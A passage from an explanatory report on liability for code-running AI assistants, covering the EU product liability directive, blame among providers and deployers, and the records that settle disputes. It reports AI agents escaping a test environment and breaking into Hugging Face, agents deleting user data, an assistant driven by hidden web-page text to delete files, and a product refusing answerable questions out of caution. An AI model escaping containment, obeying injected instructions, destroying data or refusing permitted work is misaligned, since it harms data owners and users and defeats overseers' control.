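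Only natural persons (people, not companies) can claim under the directive, and only for certain kinds of damage.

| Harm | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A patient is injured by a wrong dose after faulty software used the wrong body weight | Yes, as personal injury |
| A generated command deletes someone's family photos | Yes, but there may be no loss to compensate if a free backup exists |
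| A generated command deletes the shop's orders | No, because the shop uses the data professionally |
| The shop loses 10,000 on free delivery | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| A bank wrongly refuses someone a loan | No, for the same reason |

The exclusion of professional data also covers files that mix private and business records. If a command destroys a freelancer's mixed file, the directive gives no compensation for it, though the freelancer can claim for damage to a laptop used for both purposes. Other laws, such as contract law, may still help people and companies whose losses fall outside the directive.

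The directive excludes "information", such as the content of e-books, from its definition of a product. If a program calculates a wrong dose, the software company might argue that the dose on the screen is only information. The patient could answer that the program was defective. The patient seems to have the better argument, because the directive recognises that software can cause damage when it runs, but the courts will have to decide.

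A person injured by a defect may claim full compensation from either the application maker or the maker of the defective component, which could be the model. The model's maker is not liable if it proves that the fault lay in the application's design or in the application maker's instructions. A company that builds on an open model released without any commercial purpose is solely liable.

A warning doesn't make a defective product safe in law, and a contract can't exclude liability to the injured person. If a defect made an outsider's attack possible, the attack doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability. That could matter for prompt injection. If hidden text in a web page leads an assistant to delete someone's private files, the developer can't shift its liability to the attacker. But the injured person's own negligence can reduce the compensation.

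Under the directive, missing evidence can also count against a company. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company fails to do so, or if the product lacks logging that the law requires. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect was likely. The company can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

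EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains that it applies only to products placed on the market after that date, so no court has yet applied it to a code-running assistant. Older products stay under the 1985 directive. A substantially modified product counts as new, so a major update could bring an existing assistant under the new rules.

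### California's case against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an environment meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Hugging Face reported that the agents had gained access to five customer datasets.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The complaint alleges that the company ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments poorly and misled the public about its safety practices, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). It also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

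The state is suing under its Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, a claim over harm to rights a whole community shares. It wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and make the company give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two OpenAI organisations it is suing.

OpenAI responded that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published and to stronger safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The court has not yet decided the case.

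The case may depend largely on whether OpenAI could have foreseen the attack. The state calls it "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). But the case will offer little guidance on how to divide blame among companies, because OpenAI was provider, application maker and deployer at once. It built the models, ran the test and controlled the environment.

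### Deployer or provider?

One argument for holding deployers mostly responsible is that they choose the task, grant the permissions and know what their own data means. Claude answered Anthropic's internal test questions far better when it was given written guidance on the company's data, and no provider could write such guidance for every customer. A shop that gives an assistant full access to its database also takes a risk that the provider may never know about.

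However, a careful deployer can still be harmed by a fault it could not have detected. In the Chicago crime study, the model suddenly began to copy numbers correctly, perhaps because the company that hosted it had changed something. If the change had instead introduced errors, a deployer's earlier tests would not have revealed them. Providers also see failures across many customers, and only they can retrain the model. Similarly, the EU directive eases the burden of proof because manufacturers know far more about their products than the people injured by them.

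Some American politicians want to make providers easier to sue. Congresswoman Lori Trahan's proposed CLAIM Act would make it easier for people who are not the provider's customers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). A bipartisan group of senators would go further and make both the makers and the users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable for misuse, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

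Liability gives companies a reason to prevent harm, but it can also make them too cautious. A provider that had to pay for every wrong figure might refuse many questions its model could answer, as QueryProof did under its strict rules.

Each party should mostly be responsible for what it controls. The deployer would be responsible for its definitions and permissions, the application maker for what the interface hides and whether a deletion needs confirmation, and the provider for faults that recur across customers. This works less well for small businesses, which control settings they may not understand. The EU directive offers individuals a better solution by letting them recover the full amount from one liable company, which can then seek a contribution from the others. It does not extend this protection to small businesses, but there is a good case for giving them something similar, because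 they face much the same difficulty as consumers.

### The records that settle a dispute

Settling a dispute about a wrong figure requires finding out where the error began. The "110" that the manager read could have resulted from any of three failures.

| What the records show | Where the error began |
|---|---|
| The query had no refund filter and returned 110 | In the program |
| The query was right and returned 80, but the answer gave 110 | In the written answer |
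| The query was right but returned 110, because the table still listed the refunded order as "paid" | In the data |

The written answer is the same in all three cases. Telling them apart requires a computation record, which is the code, inputs, assumptions and results behind an answer, stored so that someone can check or rerun the computation. Settling a dispute over a deletion also requires a record of who allowed the command.

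| Record | What current products keep |
|---|---|
| Question and written answer | Usually in the chat history, unless the user deletes it |
| Code and executed result | Google's Gemini tool returns them to developers as separate parts, but the application has to store them |
| Calls to other tools | With Anthropic's programmatic tool calling, the developer's application can log every call and result |
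| Model version | Often in the system's logs |
| Data as it was at the time | Not in the chat, so the database needs a history or a saved copy |
| Assumptions | Only if the model states them or the application makes it write them down, as in an execution contract |
| Permissions | In the settings and logs of the database or hosting service |
| Who checked the answer, and how | Rarely in the system's logs |

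*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that typical logs are not enough for high-risk work. These logs record inputs, outputs, tool calls, model versions and errors, but many serious failures come from confusion over who was supposed to check what. In the bank example, such a log could contain the faulty query without showing whether an employee had looked at it before the bank rejected the applicant.

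Records can also disappear too soon. Developers can reuse one of Anthropic's containers for up to 30 days, while the AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months. A company that kept its only copy of the code and data in such a container could lose it before a customer complained.

Nobody can reliably reconstruct a missing record, because asking the same question again may produce a different query and the table may have changed. The model's account of what it did, like the agents' apologies in the Replit and PocketOS incidents, cannot replace a log.

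Even a simple record can decide a case. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's reply. Air Canada produced neither the relevant part of its contract nor any evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, so the tribunal rejected its contractual defence and accepted the fare of about $380 each way that an employee had quoted Moffatt by phone.

Access to the other side's records depends on who is asking. California's attorney general could serve OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, as the California Department of Justice announced in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). A consumer with a plausible claim under the new EU directive can ask a court to order disclosure. A shop with a purely financial loss has no such right under the directive, so its contract with the application maker should give it access to the code, results and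 logs.
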